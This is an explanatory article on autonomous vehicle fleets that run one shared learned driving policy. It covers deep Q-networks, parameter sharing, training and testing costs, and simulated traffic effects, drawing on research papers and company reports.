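# One Driving Policy in a Whole Fleet of Autonomous Vehicles: Savings, Traffic Effects and Shared Failures

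## How one deep Q-network can drive many cars

An autonomous vehicle uses software to turn readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. A company that runs a thousand such cars develops this software once and installs a copy in each car. Increasingly, the software is a neural network, a large calculation whose results depend on a great many adjustable numbers called weights, so copying the weights copies the driving software.

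A policy is the rule that turns what a vehicle observes into the action it takes. A fleet has a shared policy when every vehicle runs its own copy of the same network, with the same weights, using data from its own sensors. The deep Q-network (DQN) is a convenient learned policy to study because its method fits into a few lines of mathematics. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced it for video games. One network design learned seven Atari games from the screen image and the score, and beat a human expert at three of them. Other researchers have since used DQNs to drive simulated cars.

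### Rewards and Q-values

The DQN is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical scores for its actions, without examples of the right answer. At each step, the program picks an action based on the current situation, called the state. It then receives a score, called the reward, and moves to a new state.

Shen and Borrelli (2022), in *Multi-vehicle Conflict Resolution in Highly Constrained Spaces*, give a small example with four simulated cars stuck in a tight parking lot, two trying to leave their spaces and two trying to get in. The lot is a grid, and each car fills two cells, one for its front and one for its back. A car has seven actions: it can stop, or it can move forward or backward while steering straight, left or right. The reward adds points for arriving and subtracts points for colliding, for stopping, for each step that passes and for distance from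 the destination, but it doesn't specify how to get out of a parking space.

Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, so that the total a car tries to maximize is

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an arrival bonus of 10 points that is three steps away is worth 7.29 points now. A car can therefore learn to back up to get out sooner, even though backing up loses points immediately.

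The letter Q stands for the value of an action in a state. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the discounted reward a car can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. These values obey the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values one step later:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is any action available there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance outcomes. A car with a complete table of these values could drive just by looking up its situation and taking the action with the highest value. No table could list every possible camera image, so a DQN replaces it with a neural network, $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The network gives similar values to similar situations. In the design of Mnih and colleagues, it takes in an image and outputs one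 value for each action, so a single pass ranks all the actions.

A real car's sensors capture only part of the full state $s$. This part is the observation $o$, which replaces $s$ from here on.

### How the network learns

During training the car usually takes the action with the highest current value and sometimes a random one, so that it also tries actions with low values. Mnih and colleagues began with only random actions and lowered their share to 10% over the first million frames. Each step produces a record $(o, a, r, o')$ of what the car observed, what it did, the reward and the next observation. The records go into a replay buffer, and the training program draws small random batches from it.

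The random draw matters because consecutive moments of driving are nearly alike, so a network that learned from them in order would see very little variety. Its own choices would also determine what it learned from next. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a game in which moving left currently looks best. The training data then come mostly from the left side of the screen, and the network's estimates can get stuck there or diverge. Drawing from a buffer of older experience weakens this feedback loop.

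For each record the program compares two numbers. One is the network's present estimate for the action the car took. The other is a target, $y$, made of the reward that actually came plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a';\theta_-)$$

Training adjusts the weights to shrink the loss that Shen and Borrelli use, the average squared difference between the two numbers:

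$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\,(Q(o,a;\theta) - y)^2\,\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer, and $\theta_-$ is the weights of the target network, an older copy of the network that stays fixed between refreshes. Without that copy, every update to the network would also shift the target it is trained to match.

Some invented numbers make the step concrete. A car moves forward and loses 1 point for the time. The target network values the best action in the next position at 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $-1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 6.2$. If the network had put the move at 5, it was 1.2 too low, and the program nudges the weights so that the estimate rises a little towards 6.2. Millions of such corrections make the network. Once training is over, the policy is simply

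$$\pi(o) = \arg\max_a Q(o,a;\theta),$$

that is, take the action with the highest value. No chance remains in this rule, and two cars with the same weights and the same observation take the same action.

### Same weights, different actions

In traffic, though, two cars rarely observe the same thing. Suppose car A is driving along an empty parking lot aisle and is about to pass in front of car B, which is waiting at a corner. Both run the same network. The values below are made up.

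| Action | Car A: clear aisle ahead | Car B: another car about to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 6.1 | −4.0 |
| Stop | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Backward | 0.8 | 1.9 |

Car A drives on and car B stops, although no one programmed B to give way and the cars have no ranks. Swapping the cars' positions would swap the two columns.

Shen and Borrelli put this difference in the input. Each of their four cars receives a picture of the whole lot in which its own body and destination are orange and the other cars have other colours. The same scene therefore produces four different pictures, and the shared network can send each car a different way. The pictures also show where the other cars are headed, which a car on a public road would have to guess or learn by radio.

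### Copies, messages and central control

"One AI drives all the cars" can describe quite different systems. In the strict sense, a "shared policy" means that each car runs an independent copy of the same policy, computes its own action from its own sensors, and sends nothing to the other cars.

Cars may also exchange messages. *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palanisamy, 2019) treats communication as separate from whether the cars have the same policy. A message from a car around the corner can supply some of what a car cannot observe for itself, but the channel can fail and the information can be false.

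A central controller is one computer that gathers the positions of all the cars and commands each of them. With a plain DQN, this quickly becomes unmanageable as cars are added, because the network needs one output for every combination of the cars' actions. Four cars with seven actions each have 2,401 combinations, and ten cars have about 282 million. If each car runs its own independent copy of the network instead, each copy needs only seven outputs, however many cars are on the road.

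Shen and Borrelli's method combines independent copies of one DQN with central planning. Each copy outputs only a rough sequence of grid positions for its car. A second program then takes the sequences of all four cars and computes smooth paths for them together, keeping every pair of cars a minimum distance apart. The final collision-free paths therefore don't come from the shared network alone.

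If a central controller stops, every car stops receiving commands. Cars that each run their own copy of the network don't depend on a central controller, but they all share any flaws in that network.

### Sharing in training and copying afterwards

There are two moments at which cars can share a network, and one does not imply the other.

Parameter sharing happens during training. Shen and Borrelli store the records from all the cars in one replay buffer and use them to train one set of weights. They can do this because the cars have the same actions, the same kind of observation and the same reward, so a record from any car is valid training data for all of them.

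A developer can train a network on the experience of a single car and then copy it into any number of cars. *DeepTraffic* (Fridman, Terwilliger and Jenik, 2018), a highway simulation built for a student competition, has a setting that lets copies of an entrant's code control additional cars. Cars can also share part of a network during training and still have different policies. Palanisamy trained three simulated cars to cross an intersection, using a learning method other than the DQN. In one configuration, the cars shared only one layer of their networks, so each had its own policy.

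Whether a developer copies a network that was trained alone or trains the copies together can affect how the cars interact. In Palanisamy's formulas, the value of an action depends on the policies of all the other cars. For example, pulling out in front of a driver who brakes has a higher value than pulling out in front of one who doesn't. If a network was the only learner among pre-programmed cars, its values fit those cars' behaviour. They may no longer be right when twenty copies of the network share a road. Training the copies together partly solves this problem, because each car then learns among others that use its own policy. Palanisamy notes that a common policy also makes it easier to train many learners at once, which is usually difficult because the other learners' behaviour keeps changing in unknown ways, and names fleets in controlled environments as the practical use.

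### What commercial fleets run

Much of commercial driving software is now learned, though companies differ in how much they leave to one network. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car and smaller "student" models that learn to reproduce their output, known as distillation, and then drive the car. Waymo also trains its driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties much like those above. Its model generates whole trajectories, whereas a DQN picks from a short list of actions, and a separate layer of software in the car checks each trajectory.

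Waymo has kept to that design. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company favours fewer and larger models but rejects a single network that turns camera pixels directly into steering commands, because such a network's decisions are hard to understand. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, made the same argument against competitors' systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument.

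By contrast, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has described a single, continuously trained network that runs from the sensors to the controls, Teslarati reported. Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers, wants to share a network across different fleets. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company would rather adapt one large network to each manufacturer than build a separate one for every use.

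It is harder to establish to what extent the cars in a fleet all run one version. Waymo writes of a single "Waymo Driver", and according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025), it puts software updates, new service areas and new vehicle models through the same kind of review. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company's two software recalls of November 2026 covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. This suggests that the cars share much of their software, but it does not prove that they all had identical weights.

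Tesla's cars do not all run the same version of its Full Self-Driving software. Its robotaxis were using early builds of version 15 in July, according to IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. The first customers received version 15 on November 21, with a wider release planned for December, according to Faisal's *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (2026). Elon Musk says the robotaxis run the same version, according to Schock's *FSD 15 ist da* (2026), although customers' cars still need a driver. Older cars have a weaker computer and run "v14 lite", which Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes as distilled from the version 14 that newer cars run. So at the end of November there were probably at least three builds on the road.

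Distillation makes it harder to say whether cars share one policy or run several. The lite build has different weights, but Tesla trained it to drive like version 14, so it may well make some of the same mistakes. This is an inference that could be tested by comparing the two builds in the same situations.

### What carries over from the DQN

None of these companies says its cars are driven by a DQN. The DQN is a research model here, but some of what is true of it holds for any learned policy that a fleet shares. Networks with identical weights compute the same result from the same input, whatever method produced the weights. If the policy chooses a wrong action in some situation, every car has that flaw from the day the policy is installed, including cars that have not yet met the situation. A corrected network can likewise replace the old one in every car. How well a policy works on a given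 road also depends partly on how many neighbouring cars run it.

Results that depend on the algorithm or on a toy environment transfer less easily to real systems. How fast a DQN learns in a grid is weak evidence of how a commercial system trains, and errors peculiar to Q-learning need not occur in a network trained another way. Even the general points hold less strictly in real systems, for two reasons. Some policies choose actions at random according to learned probabilities, so identical cars may act differently in the same spot even though they have the same odds of a mistake. Some systems, such as Waymo's, also have a separate layer that checks the network's output, so the network's wrong choice affects the car's driving only if the check fails to catch it.

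## What sharing one network saves

A developer whose cars share a policy has only one network to train, test and update. Sharing does not reduce the memory or computation each car needs, because each car still stores and runs a full copy of the network.

### Weights to train and store

A small Q-network might have 40,000 weights, for example. If every car in a fleet of 4,488, the number in Waymo's November recalls, had its own network, the developer would have to train 40,000 × 4,488, or about 180 million, weights. If the cars shared one network, the developer would train only 40,000.

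All 4,488 networks would be easy to store. At four bytes per weight, their 180 million weights take up about 720 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Training them is harder, because each network has to learn from its own experience. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017) described this problem in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they applied parameter sharing to the DQN and two other learning methods. Agents with separate policies need more experience in total because they don't share any, and each extra policy adds to the memory and computing that training takes.

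If each car has its own Q-network, the total number of weights grows in proportion to the number of cars, so doubling the cars doubles the weights. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) overstate the saving from sharing one network when they write, in *A DRL-based Multiagent Cooperative Control Framework for CAV Networks*, that this number grows exponentially. Even if each network also took in the observations of every other car, the total would grow roughly with the square of the number of cars, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

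What does grow exponentially is the number of joint actions, the combinations that make a central controller unmanageable. For $n$ cars with $W$ weights per network and $|A|$ actions per car, the two quantities are

$$\text{separate weights} = nW, \qquad \text{joint actions} = |A|^n.$$

With 5 actions and 11 cars there are $5^{11}$ joint actions, about 49 million, while 11 separate networks have only 11 times the weights of one. Dong and colleagues describe this correctly in their abstract, as do Yang, Li and Jin (2022) in *A New Approach to Training Multiple Cooperative Agents for Autonomous Driving*. That paper shares weights among a few cars travelling together to reduce the computation needed for training.

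Confusing the two problems matters because they have different solutions. Letting each car decide for itself avoids the joint actions, whether or not the cars share weights. Sharing only removes the factor $n$ from the number of weights. The shared network of Dong and colleagues is itself a central controller that sends each automated car its lane-change decisions.

### One replay buffer for all the cars

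If one car encounters a stalled truck in a tunnel, its record of the event in the shared replay buffer helps train the network that all the cars will run. If the cars learned separately, each would have to encounter such a truck itself to learn from the experience.

*Parameter Sharing Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Multi Agent Driving Behaviors* (Kaushik, Phaniteja and Krishna, 2018) measured how sharing networks affects learning speed in a racing simulator. The experiment used DDPG, a relative of the DQN in which one network estimates Q-values and a second chooses the steering, throttle and brake. The cars shared both networks and the replay buffer, and each car updated the networks at every step. They learned to keep to their lane in 300 training episodes, while a single car training alone took 2,000 and cars training side by side with separate networks took 3,000.

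These figures slightly overstate what sharing saves, because an episode with six cars produces six cars' worth of experience. Multiplying episodes by cars gives a fairer comparison. The table shows a range because Kaushik and colleagues describe shared training with six cars and with eight.

| Training | Episodes | Cars learning | Episodes × cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car alone | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
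| Shared networks | 300 | 6 to 8 | 1,800 to 2,400 |
| Separate networks | 3,000 | 6 | 18,000 |

So the shared networks needed about as much driving as the lone car did. They learned sooner mainly because several cars did that driving at the same time. Compared with separate networks, sharing saves a lot of both driving and time. Of the six cars that learned separately, only the three at the front learned to drive. The three behind kept hitting them, collected penalties and learned to stay put. With shared networks, the front cars' successes would also have trained the cars at the back.

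None of these cars was close to being safe on a road. After 300 episodes of shared training, at least one car was in a collision in about 11% of time steps, and the rate was no lower after another 300 episodes.

Pooled records can also become outdated, which is a drawback for the DQN. Gupta and colleagues compared a shared DQN with a shared policy trained by TRPO, which learns from fresh experience and has no replay buffer. The DQN did worse in a game where pursuers have to surround evaders on a grid. The researchers suspected that old records were misleading it, though they didn't test this. In traffic, a stored record might show a car pulling out safely because an oncoming car braked. If the oncoming car now runs a newer version of the network that doesn't brake, the DQN learns the wrong lesson from that record. Every car in the fleet changes its behaviour whenever the shared network changes,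 so such records can go out of date quickly.

### Shared against separate networks in traffic

*Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (Su, 2025), a dissertation on simulated cars that learn to clear a lane for an ambulance or fire engine, offers a comparison closer to traffic. The cars learn by multi-agent proximal policy optimization, which adjusts a policy directly and doesn't choose actions by their Q-values, so applying the result to DQNs is an inference.

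To test the effect of parameter sharing, Su trained 15 automated cars twice, once with a single policy network for all of them and once with a separate network for each. They drove on 500 metres of three-lane road with 15 simulated human-driven cars whose behaviour was fixed. From the reward curves during training, Su concludes that sharing sped up learning and that the independent learners had more trouble finding a good way to open the lane. Su doesn't quantify the gap between the curves, so the experiment suggests that sharing helps but not by how much.

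The travel times in Su's dissertation compare cars trained to coordinate with cars that weren't. On a three-lane road with half the cars automated, the emergency vehicle took 135.9 seconds with Su's full method and 180.0 seconds with no control. The comparison leaves out the version with separate networks, so it doesn't measure the effect of sharing one.

Su limited the experiment to 15 automated cars because training that many independent networks already took a lot of computing.

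### One policy for every car in a simulator

Sharing saves the most in simulation, where one computer has to drive all the cars. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network of six million weights to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. Researchers call this self-play because the policy learns in traffic among copies of itself.

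A team at Apple ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Because all the road users shared the same weights, the computer could gather their observations into one batch and run it through the network in a single pass. A different network for each road user would have required many separate passes. This saving disappears on the road, where every car has its own computer.

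One machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs) simulated 7.2 million km of driving per hour. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at less than $5 per million km at public cloud prices, or less than $8,000 for the whole run.

At that rate, training a separate policy for each of 4,488 cars would take up to 123 years on one such machine and cost up to $36 million. The realistic alternative to one policy is perhaps three, and the two extra runs would add less than $16,000. If Gigaflow's costs are representative, the cost of training does not stop a company from running several policies in its fleet. The cost of testing each policy seems more likely to stop it.

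Gigaflow's prices do not, however, cover learning to find nearby road users in camera images, because the simulator gives the network their positions and speeds directly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out that earlier self-play results in driving all used simplified inputs of this kind, and that self-play needs billions of steps of experience. Realistic images would require more computing at each step, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expect the increase to be substantial.

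Their policy beat specialized systems on three driving benchmarks without having seen any human driving. It also averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, but that was in simulated traffic where every other road user was a copy of the same policy with its settings turned towards safety. It is not an estimate of how often the policy would crash among people. *TerraZero* (2026) calls Gigaflow the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving, but objects that it trained only on synthetic maps. (*TerraZero* also describes Gigaflow's road users as having identical dynamics. This doesn't fit the original paper, in which they differ in size and turning radius.)

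Later work has had mixed results:

- Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for real use in Tartu, Estonia. Each of their two networks had about 0.6 million weights and trained for 8 to 10 days on one GPU. On a standard set of routes in the CARLA simulator they scored 30 and 29 points, against Gigaflow's 93. They had a tenth of Gigaflow's weights, at most 630 years of driving experience and different maps, so the gap says little about sharing as such. It does suggest that a low price per kilometre doesn't guarantee a cheap good driver.
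- *DriveZero* (2026) compares self-play with ordinary training more directly. In one version the policy drove a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic, and in the other it also drove up to ten of the neighbours. Average scores were about the same. The self-play versions trained for 4,800 updates and the single-car version for 2,400, so sharing the policy brought no visible saving there.
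- Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that policies trained purely by self-play can pick up driving conventions that work among copies and are incompatible with people. They add a small amount of human driving data. Self-play may therefore cut the need for such data without removing it.

### Learning from a fleet at work

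Training can use simulated cars, which can crash as often as needed, but it can also use experience from vehicles already in service. A fleet can pool that experience without giving every vehicle the same weights. Kerbel, Ayalew and Ivanco did this with simulated trucks in *Shared Learning of Powertrain Control Policies for Vehicle Fleets* (2024). Their software takes the acceleration the driver asks for and chooses the gear and the engine or brake torque, aiming to save fuel. It doesn't drive the truck.

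Each truck trains its own policy on its own routes. It regularly sends a coordinator that policy, its Q-values and a random sample of the situations it has met. From these the coordinator fits a group policy, which is a distilled summary of what the trucks have learned. It gives more weight to a truck whose preferred actions have much higher Q-values than the average action in the same situation. The trucks get the group policy back and use it in the next round of training, where truck $i$ minimizes

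$$L_i = L_{\text{base},i} + \lambda_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_g \,\|\, \pi_i).$$

The first term is the truck's ordinary training loss. The second penalizes the truck's policy for differing from the group policy $\pi_g$, where KL measures how far apart their action probabilities are. With $\lambda_i = 0$, each truck learns alone. As $\lambda_i$ grows, the trucks behave more alike, but each still has its own weights, and the group policy never controls a truck.

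On suburban routes, the simulated fleets ended up with 8.5% better fuel economy on average than trucks that learned alone. In another test, with five trucks on 25 varied routes, sharing also made the trucks' performance much more uniform. These improvements came from pooled experience, which a company can have with or without a single network, and not from having fewer weights. A fleet of this kind has more to train than a fleet without sharing, because it has a group policy as well as one policy per truck. The trucks never met one another on the road, so the 8.5% does not measure how vehicles with similar policies interact.

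Kerbel and colleagues distilled the policies rather than the Q-values because Q-values are noisy and depend on how large each truck's rewards are. The second problem doesn't arise for a shared DQN whose cars all have the same reward.

The best evidence for pooled learning on real machines comes from robot arms. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 two-armed robots improved one shared policy by imitating the fleet's successful attempts, with extra practice on the parts that resembled recent failures. The success rate for packing a phone into its box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. With 16 robots it reached only 86.7%, and with eight it fell below its starting level. Each robot collected data for the same amount of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets had more data, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of sharing from the benefit of having more data.

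I would expect less from a car fleet that copied this method directly.

Robots can drop a phone many times with little harm, but a car can't collect failures that way on public roads. People also had to label each robot's attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene, and a larger fleet needs more of this work.

### Testing and updating

When all the cars run one network, every test of that network and every kilometre driven counts for all of them. If 4,488 cars each cover 200 km in a day, the developer gets almost 900,000 km of evidence about one policy. If each car had its own policy, the developer would get only 200 km of evidence about each, far too little to find a rare flaw.

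A flaw in a shared network also needs only one correction. The developer retrains the network, tests it and sends every car the same file to install. With separate networks, the developer would have to find out which ones had the flaw and correct each of those. A single correction still takes work, because the network uses the same weights in many situations, and changing them to fix one action can alter others. The developer therefore has to repeat old tests as well as run new ones.

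A fleet that shares one policy may still need more than one safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Because the cars' networks have identical weights, the developer can reuse evidence about how the network responds to a given input. But the cars may get different inputs, and the same response may not be right everywhere.

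In the Tartu project, for example, the map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Because yield signs are much more common in Tartu, Sisask and colleagues trained the policy to stop only when it had to give way. That was a reasonable simplification for Tartu's map, but in CARLA the same policy, with unchanged weights, ran stop signs. The researchers watched recordings of 117 violations, and in 14% of them the car created a dangerous situation.

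Hardware differs too, even between units of the same model, so the robot study tested its policies on two robots that had supplied no training data. Success on those robots is evidence that a policy works on other units of that model, but not that it works on a different model with other sensors or brakes. The same network can also drive differently depending on its settings. In Gigaflow, changing one input makes the network more likely to run red lights, so a test at the cautious setting doesn't show how it drives at the reckless one.

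A safety case also has to cover the software that works alongside the policy. For example, the truck-software developer PlusAI (2026), describing its own product, says that it trains its policy with self-play but has a separate safety layer check the proposed trajectories for collisions before the truck follows one. A developer can probably reuse one core of evidence and add to it for each vehicle model, area and software version. Waymo's reviews of new vehicles and service areas fit this pattern.

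Tests with two or three copies of a policy in traffic may not be enough to show that it is safe on a road full of them. Kaushik and colleagues trained their lane-keeping cars in a group of six, and the cars did nearly as well in a group of 15. But when Gupta and colleagues trained policies with a few simulated walkers carrying a package together, the policies often failed with more walkers. Cars following their lanes depend on each other less than walkers sharing a load do, but cars merging or crossing an intersection depend on each other a good deal.

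## What identical cars do to traffic flow

*Transfer Learning versus Multi-agent Learning regarding Distributed Decision-Making in Highway Traffic* (Schutera, Goby and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment closest to a road full of DQN copies. It ran one network in up to 11 of the 20 cars in DeepTraffic, the highway simulator from the student competition. The cars running the network slowed somewhat when the first extra copies were added, but their average speed then rose as more joined.

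### Eleven copies on one highway

DeepTraffic's highway has seven lanes. The network receives a grid of the road around its car. Each cell contains the speed the car could drive there, which is 80 mph if the cell is empty and otherwise the speed of the car occupying it. The network can speed up, slow down, move one lane left or right, or do nothing. The cars without a network choose their actions at random.

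Schutera and colleagues first looked for a good network design by training one car at a time. The best of 15 random designs averaged 64.1 mph. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best designs, raised this to 67.9 mph. Fridman and colleagues report that students in the competition reached about 76 mph, so this network was decent by the simulator's standards but far from the best.

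The researchers then used the design in two ways. In the first, they trained the network in a single car and copied its weights into the other cars. In the second, they trained the copies together, with their average speed as the goal. Either way, each car chose its own actions and could not communicate with the others.

Both versions lost speed at first, probably because the researchers had tuned the design for a single car. But a straight line fitted to the results from 1 to 11 cars rises by 0.342 mph per added car for the copied network and by 0.379 mph for the network trained alongside other cars, or about 3.4 and 3.8 mph over ten added cars.

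Those two totals differ by about 0.4 mph, but repeated tests of the same arrangement could differ by almost 0.5 mph. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that either way of training is better. Schutera and colleagues say both reached about the same level, although they expect joint training to matter more as automated cars become common.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the cars being identical. Each added copy replaced a car that drove at random, and the random cars started at 65 mph while the others started at 80. Removing a slow, erratic car would probably help traffic whatever replaced it. Isolating the effect of sharing a network would require a comparison with equally good cars running different networks, which this experiment didn't include.

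As copies of the trained car were added, the cars ran into congestion more often, even though their average speed rose. Most of the extra slowdowns were mild, and the number of times a car was boxed in on all sides stayed around 50. Schutera and colleagues think the trained cars left tight spots early and got back up to speed quickly.

These results don't measure crash risk, because DeepTraffic makes crashes impossible. A built-in safety system sets a car's speed to that of the car in front when it is exactly four cells behind, and to half that speed when it is closer. The system also blocks a lane change if another car is in the way. A network that kept choosing blocked lane changes would lose time but cause no crashes.

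### How copies coordinate without messages

A car doesn't need a message from its neighbour if it can predict what the neighbour will do. A DQN doesn't make this prediction separately, because its Q-values already reflect how other cars behaved during training.

Suppose a car could move into a gap just ahead of a neighbour. With invented numbers, moving is worth 6 if the neighbour holds back and −10 if it speeds up to close the gap, and staying in lane is worth 2. If the neighbour holds back with probability $p$, then

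$$Q(\text{move}) = 6p - 10(1-p) = 16p - 10,$$

and moving is the better choice when $p$ is above 0.75. Say that copies of the network hold back 95% of the time and other cars 60% of the time. Moving is then worth 5.2 in front of a copy and −0.4 in front of another car. Among copies, the car can use gaps that it would otherwise have to leave.

In DeepTraffic, however, the grid shows only the neighbours' speeds, not which of them are copies. The network's Q-values therefore average over the mix of cars it trained with. When 11 of the 20 cars run the network, each has 10 copies among its 19 neighbours. The average $p$ is then 0.78 and moving is worth about 2.5, slightly more than staying. If only one neighbour in twenty is a copy, moving is worth −0.1 and the car should stay. A network trained among many copies could therefore move when it should stay in traffic with few.

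Being predictable is also not enough. A policy that always pushes ahead is perfectly predictable, and two cars that both follow it will collide.

### Four copies at an intersection

Something similar happened in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection* (Gujgiczer and Szabó, 2026), which simulated a four-way intersection where cars could crash. Each car's network receives the positions, speeds and headings of the nearest cars, but no messages from other cars, and chooses whether the car speeds up, slows down or keeps its speed.

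The researchers first trained a DQN in one car among rule-based cars, which adjusted their speed to the traffic around them. The DQN learned to accelerate through the intersection as fast as it could. Sometimes it crashed, and sometimes the other cars slowed down in time. The better version, which chose an action five times a second, avoided a collision in 55% of test episodes.

Then they put the same network into four cars and removed all other traffic. Now only 12% of episodes passed without a collision.

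That comparison makes copying look worse than it was, because an episode with four cars counts as a failure if any of them collides. The share of cars that reached their destination is a fairer measure. The last column of the table gives this share, calculated from the average number of arrivals that Gujgiczer and Szabó report.

| Policy | Cars running it | Episodes without a collision | Cars that arrived |
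|---|---|---|---|
| DQN trained alone | 1 | 55% | 55% |
| The same DQN, copied | 4 | 12% | 46% |
| DQN trained together | 4 | 17% | 55% |
| PPO trained together | 4 | 62% | 51% |
| PPO with staged training | 4 | 81% | 79% |

By this measure, the policy did nine percentage points worse among copies of itself. That is still a real drop, especially since each car now had only three others to avoid, while the lone car had started among ten. The policy probably did worse because it had relied on other drivers to brake, which its copies don't do.

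Training the DQNs together brought arrivals back to 55%, but most episodes still included a collision. Gujgiczer and Szabó suspect the reward function was the cause. At each step, it rewarded driving fast as much as arriving, so rushing remained attractive even when all four cars did it.

They had more success with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the family of methods that Su used for the emergency-vehicle experiments. With the same rewards and a network of similar size, PPO avoided collisions in 62% of episodes. Some of its cars managed this by never entering the intersection, which is why only 51% arrived. The best version learned in stages:

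1. One car practised alone in light traffic.
2. Four copies practised together with no penalty for collisions. Each car's reward was half its own and half the group's average.
3. The researchers brought the collision penalty back.

The last stage raised the share of episodes without a collision from 69% to 81%, so copies can learn to take turns without exchanging messages, at least some of the time. Crashes in 19% of episodes would still be far too many for a real road. The result doesn't show that a DQN couldn't learn the same thing, because the staged version used different rewards as well as a different learning method. Each figure comes from 100 test episodes, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

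### Holding traffic back at a bottleneck

Identical cars can also help the human drivers around them. *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues, 2020) simulates a simplified version of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, in which four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

A bottleneck like this can let fewer cars through when too many arrive. In the simulation, traffic flows freely when up to about 2,300 vehicles arrive per hour. Above 2,500, a jam is almost certain, and only about 1,550 vehicles per hour get through. The jam lasts until arrivals have been low for a long time. Holding some cars back before the narrow part can therefore get more cars through in total. Traffic lights do this at some bridges, and automated cars can do it by stopping to make the drivers behind them wait.

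All the automated cars in this study run one shared policy. They learned with TD3, a refinement of the DDPG method from the racing experiment, so their training method is closer to DQN than the PPO cars' method is. They all received the same reward, based on how many vehicles had just left the bottleneck.

With 5% of cars automated, about 300 more vehicles got through per hour, an increase of roughly 20%. With 40% automated, the cars did as well as a traffic light that controls the inflow. In the heaviest traffic Vinitsky and colleagues tabulate, the best version let through 1,817 vehicles per hour with 5% automated and 2,034 with 40%.

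However, the cars that matched the traffic light received roadside data in addition to their own sensor readings. This data included the number of vehicles in the bottleneck and the average speeds on three stretches of road. When 10% of cars were automated and had only their own sensors, about 100 fewer vehicles per hour got through than with the roadside data, but this was still much better than with no control.

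#### Did the cars coordinate?

The study gives only weak evidence that they did. Each car's inputs include whether a nearby vehicle is automated, so a car could in principle treat copies differently from human drivers. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest several ways in which the cars without roadside data might manage:

- They may follow a rule that works without knowing how full the bottleneck is.
- They may infer how full it is from the movements of the vehicles they can observe.
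- They may have learned to signal to one another through their speed and spacing.

The researchers couldn't establish which of these was happening, and they call their evidence of coordination "circumstantial". A car that waits whenever the road ahead looks full would also improve the flow, without predicting what its copies will do.

There is better evidence that the right behaviour depends on how many cars use the same policy. Suppose a jam forms when more than 11 vehicles enter a bottleneck together. If 10% of cars are automated, each has nine human drivers behind it on average, so only one group of ten can enter at a time. If 20% are automated, the groups average five vehicles and two can enter together. A policy that learned at 10% to wait for the other group would waste road space at 20%.

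The simulation showed the same problem. A network trained with 10% automated cars did significantly worse at 40% than one trained for that share. Vinitsky and colleagues then trained one network on shares varying at random between 5% and 40%. With sensor and roadside data, this network let about 1,850 vehicles per hour through at every share they tested. A company whose fleet is growing would probably want to train this way, because the share of its cars on a given road changes from year to year and even hour to hour.

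#### What the simulation left out

No vehicle could change lanes during training. When the researchers later allowed lane changes, the benefit shrank sharply at low shares of automated cars, because human drivers moved out from behind a waiting automated car into a moving lane. At high shares, another automated car soon took the empty place. The simulator may exaggerate the problem because it lets vehicles switch lanes instantly. Painted lines that forbid lane changes would be a cheap remedy.

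Training was also unreliable. With 40% automated cars, rewards fluctuated in many training runs, probably because each car's behaviour kept changing while the others were learning from it. The researchers ran each experiment from 35 random starting points and reported the best result, so a typical run would do worse than the published figures. A developer could also keep the best run, since a fleet needs only one good network to copy.

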